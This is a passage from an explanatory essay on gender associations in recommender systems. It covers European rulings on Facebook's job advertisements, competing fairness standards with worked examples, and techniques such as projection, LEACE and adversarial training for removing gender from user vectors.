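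The vector may still wrong someone without harming them. Someone who secretly reads a friend's diary wrongs the friend, even if it never affects the friend's life. A company that infers users' religion from their listening and stores the result might wrong them in the same way. This argument is stronger for a deliberate inference than for a pattern no one has looked for, and it concerns privacy more than stereotyping. It also applies to auditors, who must assign users to groups before they can measure anything. An audit that sorts everyone into women and men risks reifying those categories, in Katzman and colleagues' sense.

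The practical reason to measure vectors that users never see is that companies reuse them in many models. An association that is harmless in a music player could influence who sees a job advertisement. How serious this risk is depends on where companies use the vectors.

### Facebook's job advertisements

Two European equality bodies ruled in 2025 that Facebook's delivery of job advertisements was discriminatory. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights issued Opinion 2025-17 on 18 February at the request of the women's rights foundation Clara Wichmann and the campaign group Global Witness. According to MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta’s policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model*, the institute found that Meta's Irish subsidiary had indirectly discriminated by gender against Facebook users in the Netherlands. Indirect discrimination occurs when a seemingly neutral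 practice puts one group at a particular disadvantage without sufficient justification, so the complainants didn't need to show that Meta intended to treat women and men differently. The law firm Prakken d'Oliveira explains that the institute relied on Dutch equal treatment legislation, which is based partly on European law.

In *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*, Dotto reported for CNN that the institute found the algorithm reinforced stereotypes by showing "typically female professions" mainly to women. HCAMag's *Meta engages in gender discrimination on job ad algorithm* adds that the reverse was true for men. The institute held that Meta should have monitored and adjusted the algorithm to prevent this.

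France's Défenseur des Droits, an independent rights watchdog, reached a similar conclusion on 10 October. Global Witness had brought that case too, with the women's groups Fondation des Femmes and Femmes Ingénieures (Digital Watch, *Meta rejects French ruling over gender bias in Facebook job ads*). According to the decision, the system treats Facebook's users "differently because of their gender" (quoted in HCAMag, *Regulator rules that Facebook's job ads algorithm is discriminatory*). Reuters reported in November that Meta had rejected the ruling (*Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm*, 2025). Neither finding is a court judgment.

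The Dutch finding involves both kinds of harm, since the institute objected to the reinforcement of stereotypes as well as to unequal access to vacancies. The allocative harm is much easier to establish, because a complainant has to show who saw the advertisement and who didn't, but doesn't have to prove that it conveyed a stereotype or changed anyone's beliefs. Of the four premises, the case for allocative harm needs only the one that the system changes what people see, plus the fact that a job is worth having.

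The findings don't show that learned vectors caused the skew, because an algorithm could produce the same result by predicting clicks in other ways. An association score would help Meta's engineers find the cause, but the duty the Dutch institute described concerns who receives the advertisements. Checking whether Meta meets that duty requires delivery records broken down by gender.

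## What level of association counts as fair

Whether an association score of 0.2 is fair depends on what the score should be. The harm that Beattie and colleagues describe is a model that drives people towards gendered listening habits they might not otherwise have had. To detect that, an auditor would have to compare the model with what people would have played anyway. Zero is the obvious target because it means "no association" in their scores, but it is the wrong baseline for true crime, which men and women would play at different rates even without the model.

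Each reference value therefore reflects an idea of fairness. The main ideas, which conflict even in a very simple case, are no association, the same association as in people's behaviour, no effect of gender once a person's history is known, equal accuracy for each group, and a model that never receives gender.

### One genre and 200 listeners

Suppose 60 of 100 women and 30 of 100 men like a genre. A perfect recommender shows it to exactly those 90 people, so it recommends the genre to 60% of the women and 30% of the men.

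Showing the genre to 45 women and 45 men makes the rates equal, but 15 women who like the genre miss out and 15 men who don't like it are shown it. Other equal rates do no better. If the system shows the genre to $r$ people in each group, with $r$ between 30 and 60, then $60 - r$ women miss out and $r - 30$ men get an unwanted recommendation. The two numbers always add up to 30, and the total is higher if $r$ is outside that range.

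The table assumes that the system knows only each person's gender and whether they like the genre.

| Standard | 60 women, 30 men | 45 of each | 60 of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal rates | No | Yes | Yes |
| Same gap as in behaviour | Yes | No | No |
| No effect of gender once taste is known | Yes | No | No |
| Equal share reached among those who like the genre | Yes (100%, 100%) | No (75%, 100%) | Yes (100%, 100%) |
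| Equal share reached among those who don't | Yes (0%, 0%) | No (0%, 21%) | No (0%, 43%) |
| Works without knowing gender | Yes | No | No |

The perfect recommender therefore meets every standard except equal rates, and showing the genre to 45 people of each gender meets only the equal-rates standard.

### No association

Equal recommendation rates are a form of demographic parity, also called statistical parity. A broader version is recommendation independence, which *Fairness in Ranking* (2021) attributes to Kamishima and colleagues. It requires the whole distribution of predicted ratings to be the same for women and men. Neutral representation goes further and requires the user vectors to contain no information about gender.

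The usual scores all take some version of this standard for granted:

| Score | Reference value | What counts as fair |
|---|---|---|
| Association score (EAA) | 0 | An item is equally close to women and men on average |
| Direction score (R-RIPA) | 0 | A set of items doesn't lean towards either end of the attribute direction on average |
| Representation AUC | 0.5 | A classifier can't tell women's vectors from men's |

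Representation AUC is the strictest test, because two groups can have the same average and still be easy to tell apart. Even a harmless vector, one that contains only the person's own taste, can fail it. Suppose each user's vector is a single number that records whether they like the genre. A random woman has a higher number than a random man 42% of the time and ties with him 46% of the time, which gives an AUC of 0.65.

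Parity has a practical advantage: an auditor can check it without knowing what people really like. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak, 2026) says that many legal and professional frameworks have adopted parity for this reason. It recommends first checking whether the groups differ in the outcome being predicted. *Beyond Parity* (Yao and Huang, 2017) objects that parity is appropriate only when preferences are unrelated to the attribute. In the genre example, preferences are related to the attribute, and equal rates lead to 30 errors.

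### The same association as in behaviour

A calibrated recommender reproduces each group's tastes in the right proportions. Bias disparity uses this standard, since it is zero when a genre's share of recommendations equals its share of a group's choices. Yao and Huang's "value unfairness" applies a similar idea to predicted ratings. For $n$ items, it is

$$U_{\text{val}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\Bigl|\bigl(\bar y_j^{W} - \bar y_j^{M}\bigr) - \bigl(\bar r_j^{W} - \bar r_j^{M}\bigr)\Bigr|$$

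where $\bar y_j$ is a group's average predicted rating for item $j$ and $\bar r_j$ its average actual rating. In the four-user table, women played song A two more times than men did, and the model predicts the same gap. Value unfairness is zero, although the song has a strong association with women.

This standard respects people's choices and isolates what the recommender adds to them. But it treats the existing gap as correct, whatever caused it. It also compares only averages, so a system could match the women's overall rate of 60% by showing the genre to the 40 women who dislike it and only 20 of the 60 who like it.

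### Leaving gender out

Fairness through unawareness counts a model as fair if it doesn't use a sensitive attribute, such as gender, as an input. A model that learns only from people's histories meets this standard. It gives two people with the same history the same recommendations, and the company doesn't have to collect anyone's gender. Vassøy and Langseth (2023), in *Consumer-side Fairness in Recommender Systems*, report that researchers widely disregard the standard because other data can carry the same bias. The podcast model, for instance, kept most of its gender association after gender was removed from its inputs.

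The model can still count as fair if gender is allowed to influence recommendations through a person's own listening. *Beyond Personalization* (2019) takes the stricter view that job recommendations should be independent of an applicant's gender, which also rules out this indirect influence.

Counterfactual fairness tries to settle the matter by asking what would have happened to the same person if their gender had been different. The answer depends on what gender causes. *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017), by Kusner and colleagues, considers a simple model of this kind:

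$$X = \alpha A + e$$

Suppose $X = \alpha A + e$, where $X$ is the hours of true crime someone listens to each week, $A$ is 1 for women and 0 for men, and $e$ is a personal taste unrelated to gender. If $\alpha$ is 2, a woman who listens for five hours and a man who listens for three both have $e = 3$. A counterfactually fair recommender gives them the same recommendations, while one that uses only listening hours recommends true crime more strongly to the woman. Because $e$ has the same distribution in both groups, recommendations based on it also satisfy demographic parity.

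In *Personalized Counterfactual Fairness in Recommendation*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2021) apply this stricter idea. They assume that gender influences a user's history, so they require user vectors to be independent of gender, with an ideal AUC of 0.5. In practice, this is the same as neutral representation. Yet they argue that counterfactual fairness is more reasonable than forcing universities to admit women and men at equal rates, since the two groups may prefer different subjects.

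University admissions show why that defence is doubtful. Suppose one department admits 60% of its applicants and another 20%, regardless of gender. If 80 of 100 men but only 20 of 100 women apply to the first, the university admits 52 men and 28 women. The gap in the totals is absent within each department, which is an example of Simpson's paradox. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves that in this kind of case, if nothing else influences both gender and the other variables, Kusner and colleagues' definition implies equal overall admission rates, so the definition would count this university as unfair.

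Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) go further in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, arguing that the two standards are essentially equivalent. Silva (2024), a co-author of the original paper, disagrees in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, pointing out that parity concerns group totals, while counterfactual fairness concerns individuals. If a system shows a genre to 50 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men, the rates are equal, but every one of these people might have got the opposite result if their gender had been different.

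Silva's objection is sound. Under the right causal assumptions, unequal rates in an audit can show that a system is not counterfactually fair, but equal rates can't show that it is. An auditor also has to decide which effects of gender are acceptable. Li and colleagues describe a standard that permits an effect through a "resolving variable", which could be the choice of department in the admissions example. The more lenient standard treats listening history as a resolving variable, so gender may affect recommendations only through what a person has played.

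### Equal accuracy

Accuracy can also be the thing that a system equalises. Write $\hat y = 1$ if the system recommends an item, $y = 1$ if the person likes it, and $s$ for their group. Equal opportunity requires

$$P(\hat y = 1 \mid y = 1, s = W) = P(\hat y = 1 \mid y = 1, s = M)$$

so that women and men who like an item are equally likely to get it. Equalised odds adds the same condition for people who don't like it.

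Bargh and colleagues show that equalised odds and demographic parity can both hold only if the groups have the same underlying rates or the classifier is random. The genre example shows why. If the system reaches a share $t$ of the people who like the genre and a share $f$ of those who don't, the difference between the women's and men's rates is

$$(0.6t + 0.4f) - (0.3t + 0.7f) = 0.3\,(t - f)$$

This is zero only when $t = f$, which means the system ignores whether people like the genre. Bargh and colleagues describe a hypothetical bank that, in both age groups, selects 30% of the mortgage applicants who would repay on time and 30% of those who wouldn't. The bank meets both standards, but its selection is no better than random.

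Equal opportunity alone is easier to combine with parity. Showing the genre to 60 people of each gender satisfies both, but produces 30 unwanted recommendations. How much such errors matter depends on the setting. Vassøy and Langseth note that a loan applicant is happy to be approved by mistake, whereas a mistaken recommendation is just an item the user doesn't care for. In a short list, it also takes the place of something better.

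Requiring equal accuracy allows groups to have different tastes and directly addresses whether a service works equally well for everyone. But it requires a reliable record of what people like, and a measure that ignores the direction of errors can hide bias. In an example from Yao and Huang, a system predicts women's interest in courses half a point too low and men's half a point too high. The errors are the same size, so Yao and Huang's measure of "absolute unfairness" is zero, even though the system steers women away from the courses and men toward them.

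List length can also make a group with broader tastes appear to get worse service, even when every recommendation is right. If one person likes ten films and another likes 100, a perfect list of ten includes all of the first person's favourites but only a tenth of the second's.

### Non-parity unfairness

Yao and Huang also describe a measure of demographic parity for predicted ratings, based on Kamishima and colleagues' work:

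$$U_{\text{par}} = \bigl|\,\bar y^{W} - \bar y^{M}\bigr|$$

Here $\bar y^W$ and $\bar y^M$ are the average predictions for women and men across all items, so differences in opposite directions cancel out. In the four-user table, both groups average two plays, so non-parity is zero even though every song is associated with a gender.

The experiments in "Beyond Parity" show that reducing non-parity can make other kinds of unfairness worse. They simulated 400 students and 300 courses, with unequal groups and uneven data on who had rated what. Penalising non-parity during training lowered it from 0.36 to 0.25 but raised value unfairness from 0.65 to 0.70. Penalising value unfairness instead lowered value unfairness to 0.25 and cut the prediction error by more than half. On real MovieLens ratings, the differences were much smaller. Women and men gave action films the same average rating, 3.45,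 but men had rated 83 of them each and women 52, a difference in viewing that a measure based on average ratings misses.

Krause and colleagues use a version that takes the gap for each item before averaging, so opposite gaps no longer cancel. The four-user table scores 2 on this version. They argue that even this version can't show whether a correction has changed the rankings. Multiplying every prediction by 0.1 reduces the score from 2 to 0.2 but leaves every list the same. Random predictions would also bring the score close to zero, but they would make the recommendations useless.

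Their first remedy replaces predicted scores with ranks:

$$U_{\text{par}}^{\text{rank}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\bigl|\,\bar k_j^{W} - \bar k_j^{M}\bigr|$$

where $\bar k_j$ is an item's average position in a group's lists. Rescaling the predictions has no effect on this measure, and its unit is easy to understand. A value of 2 means that items are on average two places apart for women and men. It does, however, treat a move from first place to third the same as a move from 81st to 83rd, which few users would notice.

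Their second remedy, the de-biasing correlation coefficient (DCC), checks whether a correction moved the right items. In their data on adult education courses, women chose a course on baking a vegan Black Forest cake 38% of the times it was on offer, and men 9%. A correction aimed at parity should move this course down women's lists and up men's. The DCC is the average of two rank correlations, one for each group, between how far each course moved up that group's lists and how much more the other group liked it. A value near 1 means the changes closely follow this pattern, and a value near zero means most of them have some other cause.

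The DCC shows the direction of the changes but not how much of the gap remains. A correction that moved every course by a tiny amount in the right order would score 1. The DCC also treats parity as the goal, so a system would get no credit for preserving genuine differences in taste.

In Krause and colleagues' tests, the practical difference seems smaller than the theoretical one. The three corrections they compared ranked in the same order on non-parity, its rank version and the DCC. The weakest correction narrowed the average ranking gap from 3.8 places to 2.2, but its DCC was only 0.35. The DCC was therefore most useful for revealing side effects.

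### Taste or past constraint

If the data on what people like is correct, the perfect recommender in the genre example is better for listeners than any system with equal rates. The case for equal rates is stronger when the data is wrong, and Vassøy and colleagues choose between the standards on this basis. They suggest that career data may exaggerate the differences between groups, because many historically gendered occupations are more balanced today. Where differences in taste have been more stable, they think it may be better to trust the data and aim for equal performance.

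In an example from Yao and Huang, women rarely get recommendations for science courses, so they rate few of them, and the system can't learn which women would enjoy them. Suppose the record in the genre example has a similar gap, and another 15 men would like the genre but have never come across it. The "perfect" recommender misses all of them. Recommending the genre to 45 men and 45 women is a poor remedy, because the system can't identify these men. If it picks 15 of the 70 men with no recorded interest at random, it will reach about three of them, and 15 women will still lose a recommendation they wanted.

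Offering items at random is a better way to find out. Krause and colleagues had people choose among four randomly drawn courses, so unequal exposure during the study can't explain why women picked the cake course more often, though upbringing and social expectations still could. This kind of experiment can't determine whether a preference shaped by them deserves the same respect as any other.

The stakes also differ between jobs and podcasts. Someone who misses a podcast can easily find another, but missing a vacancy can lower a person's income for years. An unwanted job advertisement takes only a moment to ignore. This favours showing vacancies more widely, even if that produces many unwanted recommendations.

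Petrulionyte, Mairal and Arbel (2026), in *Directly Optimizing Mean Demographic Parity for Nonlinear Regression*, propose as a compromise that job recommendations offer each group the same average salary, but not necessarily the same distribution of salaries. Groups may differ in their preferences or constraints, such as a need for remote work or a short commute, and forcing salary to be fully independent of the group attribute could make the recommendations less useful to everyone. If $f(X)$ is the recommended salary and $A$ the attribute, the condition is that $\mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid A]$ is the same for every value of $A$.

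This standard would allow strong associations between particular jobs and women or men, as long as average pay was equal. It would also allow troubling outcomes. If women see jobs paying €40,000, €50,000 and €60,000, and men see jobs paying €30,000, €50,000 and €70,000, both averages are €50,000, but only men see the best-paid job. Petrulionyte and colleagues acknowledge that equalising averages doesn't control such differences, and they didn't test their method on job recommendations. A need for flexible hours may also result from an unequal share of childcare, so choosing flexible jobs may reflect constraint rather than taste.

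For podcasts, users could choose the standard. Li and colleagues' system lets each person select the attributes that shouldn't influence their recommendations, so one listener can exclude gender and another can exclude age. Letting users choose is less suitable for jobs, because people can't easily tell which vacancies they aren't seeing and may have no reason to change the setting.

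## Methods for removing the association and what they leave behind

A service may decide that gender shouldn't influence its recommendations, or let each user decide. An engineer then has to remove gender from a model that learned it from users' behaviour. Beattie and colleagues found with podcasts that dropping gender as an input isn't enough. The engineer can edit the trained vectors, train the model so that gender is harder to detect in them, or change the user histories in the training data.

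### Subtracting the attribute direction

Projection removes the part of a user's vector that lies along an attribute direction. If $v$ is a direction of length one, the dot product $p_u \cdot v$ measures how far the user's vector extends along it. The corrected vector is

$$p_u' = p_u - (p_u \cdot v)\,v$$

In the four-user table, the difference between the women's and men's averages points along the second number, so $v$ is (0, 1). A woman's vector (1.414, 1) has a component of 1 along $v$, and a man's vector (1.414, −1) has a component of −1. Subtracting these components leaves all four users with the vector (1.414, 0), and every predicted count is 1.414² = 2. The model can no longer personalise its predictions, because the users' tastes differed only by gender.

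Real users differ in many ways besides gender, so projecting out the gender direction normally removes only part of their taste. But it can remove more than gender. Suppose gardeners have the vector (1, 0) and board-game players (0, 1), and women garden more often while men play more board games. The gender direction is then (1, −1), scaled to length one. Projection moves both groups to (0.5, 0.5), which erases the difference between a woman who gardens and a woman who plays board games.

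With dot-product scoring, correcting the user vectors is enough to change the recommendations, because a song's component along $v$ no longer affects any score. But the song vectors stay the same, so Song A still has a direction score of 0.577, and another team that reuses them will inherit the association.

*Neural Fair Collaborative Filtering* (Islam, Keya and colleagues, 2020) applied projection to recommending careers and college majors. Most people list only one of these, which is too little data to learn from, so the researchers first trained a neural recommender on film ratings or Facebook likes. They then projected gender out of the user vectors and trained the recommender on careers or majors with those vectors fixed. In this last stage, they also penalised it for giving women and men different average probabilities for the same career.

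The table shows what each correction did on its own. Accuracy is the share of test users whose real career ranked in the top five of 17, or whose real major ranked in the top ten of about 100. The gender ratio divides the larger of the average predicted probabilities for women and men by the smaller, so 1 means parity. It is calculated from the paper's fairness measure, the logarithm of this ratio averaged over careers or majors.

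| | Careers: accuracy | Careers: gender ratio | Majors: accuracy | Majors: gender ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 66.7% | 1.21 | 55.9% | 1.46 |
| Projection only | 66.7% | 1.10 | 55.7% | 1.44 |
| Penalty only | 66.5% | 1.13 | 55.6% | 1.37 |
| Both | 67.0% | 1.09 | 55.1% | 1.35 |

The corrections barely reduced accuracy. Projection halved the excess ratio for careers but hardly changed it for majors. If the projected vectors had contained no information about gender, the network could not have treated women and men differently, no matter how skewed the data on majors were. Some of the remaining gap may be sampling noise, but a ratio of 1.44 suggests that the vectors still contained much of the gender information.

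Wang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *User Acceptance of Gender Stereotypes in Automated Career Recommendations*, applied the same projection to a recommender of college majors trained on Facebook likes but not gender. They report fairer recommendations with no loss of accuracy. But they compared it with a system designed to base its suggestions on the choices of people of the same gender, so the improvement can't all be due to projection. Islam and colleagues found a very similar design less accurate than an ordinary neural recommender (41.9% against 55.9%) and no fairer (a ratio of 1.50 against 1.46).

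### Why words still cluster by gender

Language researchers had already found that projection can hide an association without removing it. Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, tested word vectors that Bolukbasi and colleagues had corrected by setting the gender component of every gender-neutral word to zero. They took the 500 words most strongly associated with each gender before the correction and used an algorithm to group them into two clusters by similarity. The clusters matched the words' original gender association 92.5% of the time, compared with 99.9% before the correction.

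A non-linear classifier trained on 1,000 of the most gendered words could also predict whether 4,000 others had leaned male or female before projection. Its accuracy was 88.9%, compared with 98.3% on the original embeddings. The classifier still worked because projection leaves most distances between words nearly unchanged. For example, "nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver".

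The test uses extreme cases, which makes clustering easier. It also treats any similarity between formerly gendered words as remaining bias, although some of them, such as "bra" and "breastfeeding", are also related in meaning. In recommenders, too, the similarity that remains is not necessarily bias. After projection, sports podcasts will still be close to each other and to the people who listen to them. This closeness lets a classifier guess gender, but it also makes the recommendations useful.

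### Repeated projection

*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection. The engineer trains a linear classifier to predict gender, removes the direction it relied on, and trains a new classifier on what remains. This continues until no linear classifier predicts gender better than guessing.

After 35 rounds on word vectors, a linear classifier's accuracy had fallen from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network still reached 85.0%. Each round also removes one dimension, so 35 rounds would reduce a recommender's 64-dimensional vectors to 29 dimensions.

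The method needs so many rounds partly because a classifier's direction is not the same as the direction between the groups' averages. In the earlier example, where women and men differ by 2 on each of two numbers, removing the classifier's direction closes the first gap but leaves 1.98 of the second for the next classifier to find. Removing the direction between the averages closes both gaps at once.

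*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) confirmed this on word vectors. A single projection along the difference of averages protected against linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of repeated projection, and it changed the words' nearest neighbours less. Repeated projection gave better WEAT scores, but according to the paper it probably doesn't remove subtler forms of bias.

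Another way to avoid losing dimensions is to use a non-linear classifier, as in *Shielded Representations* (2023). If $f(x)$ is the classifier's log-odds that a user is a woman, each step moves the vector to

$$x' = x - \frac{f(x)}{\lVert\nabla f(x)\rVert^2}\,\nabla f(x)$$

The gradient $\nabla f(x)$ is the direction in which the log-odds rise fastest, so the step takes each user roughly to where the classifier gives even odds. Different users move in different directions, and the vectors keep all their dimensions. But the method targets only the classifiers that the engineer trains, and another kind of classifier may still detect the association.

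### Linear erasure in one step

*LEACE* (2023) gives an exact formula for the smallest edit that prevents linear classifiers from predicting group membership. It relies on a theorem that no linear classifier can do better than a constant guess if, and only if, every group has the same average vector. Equal average vectors are sufficient because a linear classifier's average score for a group is its score for the group's average vector, so every group gets the same average score.

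The method first rescales the vectors so that they vary equally in every direction, then removes the direction that correlates with the attribute, and finally undoes the rescaling. For two groups, the formula reduces to

$$r(x) = x - \frac{w \cdot (x-\mu)}{w \cdot \delta}\,\delta, \qquad w = \Sigma^{-1}\delta$$

where $\mu$ is the average of all users, $\delta$ the difference between the groups' averages and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix of the vectors. The correction moves each user along the difference of averages, but the classifier-like direction $w$ determines how far.

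The difference between ordinary projection and the formula above can be large. In the example with two unequal numbers, suppose there are equally many women and men, with the average woman at (1, 1) and the average man at (−1, −1). Consider a woman at (1, 6), whose second number is unusually high for reasons unrelated to gender. Ordinary projection along the difference of averages moves her to (−2.5, 2.5), which removes half of what set her apart from the average woman and distorts her first number. The formula moves her to (−0.05, 4.95), which keeps nearly all of what set her apart.

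The guarantee applies only to the usual training losses, such as the logistic loss. A simple cut-off can still partly separate groups with equal averages. If three women have the values 1, 1 and −2 and three men have −1, −1 and 2, labelling everyone above zero a woman and everyone else a man is right for four of the six. The guarantee holds exactly only for the users whose vectors the engineer used to fit the formula. It does not cover non-linear classifiers or a recommender that feeds the vectors into a neural network.

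Even with dot-product scoring, equal averages don't ensure equal recommendations. In the earlier example of horror, romance, war films and musicals, women and men already have the same average vector, so the formula changes nothing, and no woman shares a top film with any man.

### When taste and gender are linked

Linear erasure always removes some useful information when the attribute is related to what the system predicts. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a task with two outcomes. In the genre example, 60% of women and 30% of men like a genre, so erasing gender also removes some information about who likes it.

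Suppose a linear score averages $m_1$ for people who like the genre and $m_0$ for people who don't, and gender makes no difference within either group. By the same arithmetic as for equalised odds, the women's average minus the men's is then $0.3\,(m_1 - m_0)$. Linear erasure makes this difference zero, so either $m_1$ equals $m_0$ and the score no longer reflects who likes the genre, or gender must make a difference among people with the same taste. Erasure can therefore create, or leave in place, a gender effect that violates the "no effect of gender once taste is known" standard.

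The alternative from He et al. uses one correction for everyone to remove the average difference between women's and men's vectors, separately among people with the same outcome. It does not remove the information about gender that taste itself carries. Knowing only whether someone likes the genre predicts gender with an AUC of 0.65, and the method is meant to keep the vector from adding anything to that.

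The new version of linear erasure was tested on image vectors, not recommenders. In chest X-rays, the task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the sensitive attribute was whether the patient had a chest tube. Ordinary linear erasure reduced diagnostic performance and left the tube detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. The new version recovered most of the lost performance without making the tube substantially easier to detect among those patients. It would be harder to use in a recommender, because the X-ray task has one outcome to condition on, while a catalogue may have thousands of items.

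### Training against an adversary

Adversarial training tries to keep the attribute out of the vectors while the recommender is learning. A second network, the adversary, tries to predict each user's gender from their vector, and the recommender learns to make accurate recommendations while defeating it. If $\theta$ stands for the recommender's parameters, $\omega$ for the adversary's and $d_u$ for the user's gender, the objective is

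$$\min_{\theta}\,\max_{\omega}\;\; L_{\text{rec}}(\theta) \;-\; \lambda \sum_u L_{\text{adv}}\bigl(h_\omega(p_u),\, d_u\bigr)$$

$L_{\text{rec}}$ is the recommendation error, $L_{\text{adv}}$ is the error of the adversary $h_\omega$, and $\lambda$ is the weight on hiding gender. Training adjusts the adversary to reduce $L_{\text{adv}}$ and the recommender to increase it.

A gradient reversal layer lets ordinary training software handle both aims. It passes the vector to the adversary unchanged. On the way back, it multiplies the gradient by $-\lambda$, so that the update which makes the adversary better makes the vectors harder for it to read. The user's vector therefore changes by

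$$p_u \leftarrow p_u - \alpha\left[\frac{\partial L_{\text{rec}}}{\partial p_u} - \lambda\,\frac{\partial L_{\text{adv}}}{\partial p_u}\right]$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size. Take a woman from the four-user table, whose second number is 1, and an adversary that gives her a 73% chance of being a woman. Raising her second number would reduce the adversary's error at a rate of 0.27. With a step size of 0.1 and $\lambda = 1$, the reversed update instead lowers the number to 0.973, closer to the men's. The recommendation error then pulls it back up, because she really did play song A three times. Where the two forces balance depends on $\lambda$.

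Resheff and colleagues brought this method to recommenders in 2018 and tested it on MovieLens with ten-dimensional vectors. At $\lambda = 0.1$, accuracy in predicting gender and age fell to about the level of always guessing the largest group. The share of users whose held-out film appeared in their top ten fell from 3.05% to 2.88%.

They also tested whether other types of classifier could recover gender, but ran this test on the version with $\lambda = 1$, which had lost a fifth of its hits. None was noticeably more accurate than always guessing "male", but accuracy alone is a weak test, as AdaBoost's results on the raw ratings showed.

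### How much gender was left

Ganhör, Penz and colleagues (2022) ran a stricter test in *Unlearning Protected User Attributes in Recommendations with Adversarial Training*. They added an adversary to a variational autoencoder and tested the model on users left out of training. After training, they froze the recommender and trained a new network, the attacker, to predict gender from the recommender's vectors. They measured recommendation quality with NDCG, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives more credit for relevant items near the top of the list.

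| | Attacker's balanced accuracy | NDCG |
|---|---|---|
| MovieLens 1M, standard model at its best | 0.707 | 0.621 |
| MovieLens 1M, standard model after full training | 0.693 | 0.591 |
| MovieLens 1M, adversarial model | 0.572 | 0.593 |
| Music, standard model at its best | 0.717 | 0.211 |
| Music, standard model after full training | 0.717 | 0.206 |
| Music, adversarial model | 0.609 | 0.206 |

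On films, the adversarial model removed about two thirds of the attacker's advantage over guessing, and its NDCG was 4.5% lower than the best standard model's. On music, it removed about half of the advantage, and its NDCG was 2.4% lower.

Ganhör and colleagues caution that part of this loss comes from how they selected the final models. They took the standard model from the point in training where its recommendations were best, but the adversarial model from the point where its adversary did worst. That was usually near the end, when both models had already begun to overfit. The adversarial model was no less accurate than a standard model trained to the end.

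A service that used the method would still lose some recommendation quality, because gender became hard to predict only late in training, after the recommendations had started to get worse. Choosing a model by both recommendation quality and how hard gender is to predict might reduce this loss, but the researchers left that for later work.

The new attackers consistently did better than the adversaries from training. On MovieLens, the adversary's balanced accuracy came close to 0.5 once $\lambda$ was large enough, but the attackers' stayed higher. During training, the vectors keep changing in ways that lower the adversary's accuracy, whereas a new attacker learns from fixed vectors and can be trained for as long as necessary.

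In the four-user table, suppose the adversary has learned to label a user female when the second number is positive. If training then moves the women to −0.2 and the men to 0.2, the adversary mislabels everyone, but a new classifier could label everyone correctly. When Resheff and colleagues trained vectors of fifty numbers with $\lambda = 1$, gender could be predicted with 86.0% accuracy, up from 77.8% without an adversary. They suspect that the learning rate was too high and training diverged.

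### Several attributes at once

A recommender trained to hide users' gender may still reveal their age. *Simultaneous Unlearning of Multiple Protected User Attributes From Variational Autoencoder Recommenders* (Escobedo, Ganhör and colleagues, 2024) uses a variational autoencoder with one adversary for gender and another for age, each with its own strength. The age adversary predicts a number instead of a category.

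On MovieLens, the version that hid gender best used two adversaries, one for gender and one for age. It reduced an attacker's balanced accuracy in guessing gender from 69.8% to 57.1% and raised the attacker's average error in guessing age from about 8.7 years to 10.1. NDCG fell by 2.4%. Using only the gender adversary reduced balanced accuracy to 59.1% with nearly the same loss of NDCG, but left age as easy to guess as before. The difference between 57.1% and 59.1% is small compared with the variation between test groups, so the main benefit of the second adversary was making age harder to guess. On music data, balanced accuracy for gender fell from 67.0% to 52.8% and NDCG fell by 3.3%, while the error for age barely changed.

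Adversarial training has to start again whenever the list of attributes changes. *LEGO* (Yu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) instead edits the user vectors after training. For each attribute, it adjusts a copy of the vectors to reduce the estimated information they carry about that attribute, while limiting how far they may move. It then takes a weighted average of the copies, using the weights that leave the least information about all the attributes together.

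Averaging can bring back the information removed from each copy. Suppose a vector's first number reveals gender and its second reveals age. One copy sets the first number to zero and the other sets the second to zero, but their average keeps half of each number, so a classifier can predict both attributes. Yu and colleagues prove a bound on how much worse their shortcut can be than removing all the attributes jointly. The bound doesn't limit how much information remains. It is also loose, because it stays above zero even when the vectors aren't allowed to change and the two methods give identical results.

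The method still did well in the experiments. These are average changes relative to the uncorrected models, across three data sets, three types of recommender and up to three attributes.

| | Attacker's balanced accuracy | NDCG |
|---|---|---|
| Adding random noise to user vectors | −13% | −48% |
| Aligning the groups' distributions, one attribute at a time | −21% | −6% |
| Adversarial training | −18% | −30% |
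| Yu and colleagues' method | −24% | −3% |

Noise does badly because it damages the whole vector, not only the part related to the attribute. The averages also count any fall in the attacker's accuracy as an improvement, even below chance. For one model on MovieLens 1M, balanced accuracy for gender was 47.5%, with little variation between runs, so reversing the attacker's answers would raise it to 52.5%.

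The 30% loss for adversarial training is far above the 2% to 5% that its developers found. Yu and colleagues extended the method to two types of recommender it wasn't designed for, but NDCG also fell by more than half, on average, on the original type. The experiments split the data differently and probably differ in tuning, which adversarial training is sensitive to. Public code makes such discrepancies easier to investigate, and *Reproducibility Companion Paper* (2025) provides it for another method that edits vectors after training. *FedAU2* (2025) adapts adversarial training to federated recommenders, which learn without collecting everyone's data in one place.

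### Changing the history

Adding items to a user's history or removing them can also disguise the attribute before the data reaches the model. Ganhör and colleagues cite an early example, *BlurMe* (2012), which obscures gender in people's ratings. A user could do this without the company's cooperation.

In the four-user table, a woman has played songs A and B three times each and songs C and D once each. If she plays C and D one more time each, and the song vectors stay fixed, her second number falls from 1 to 0.5. The model still ranks A and B first for her, but because the number is positive, a classifier can still identify her as a woman. If she instead adds two plays of each, the number falls to zero and the model predicts three plays of every song, so her recommendations are no longer personal.

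Her first number has risen from 1.41 to 2.12 because she appears to play more music. If only women disguised their histories, this increase would reveal their gender just as clearly. Women and men have to make comparable changes, which is difficult to arrange if users act alone.

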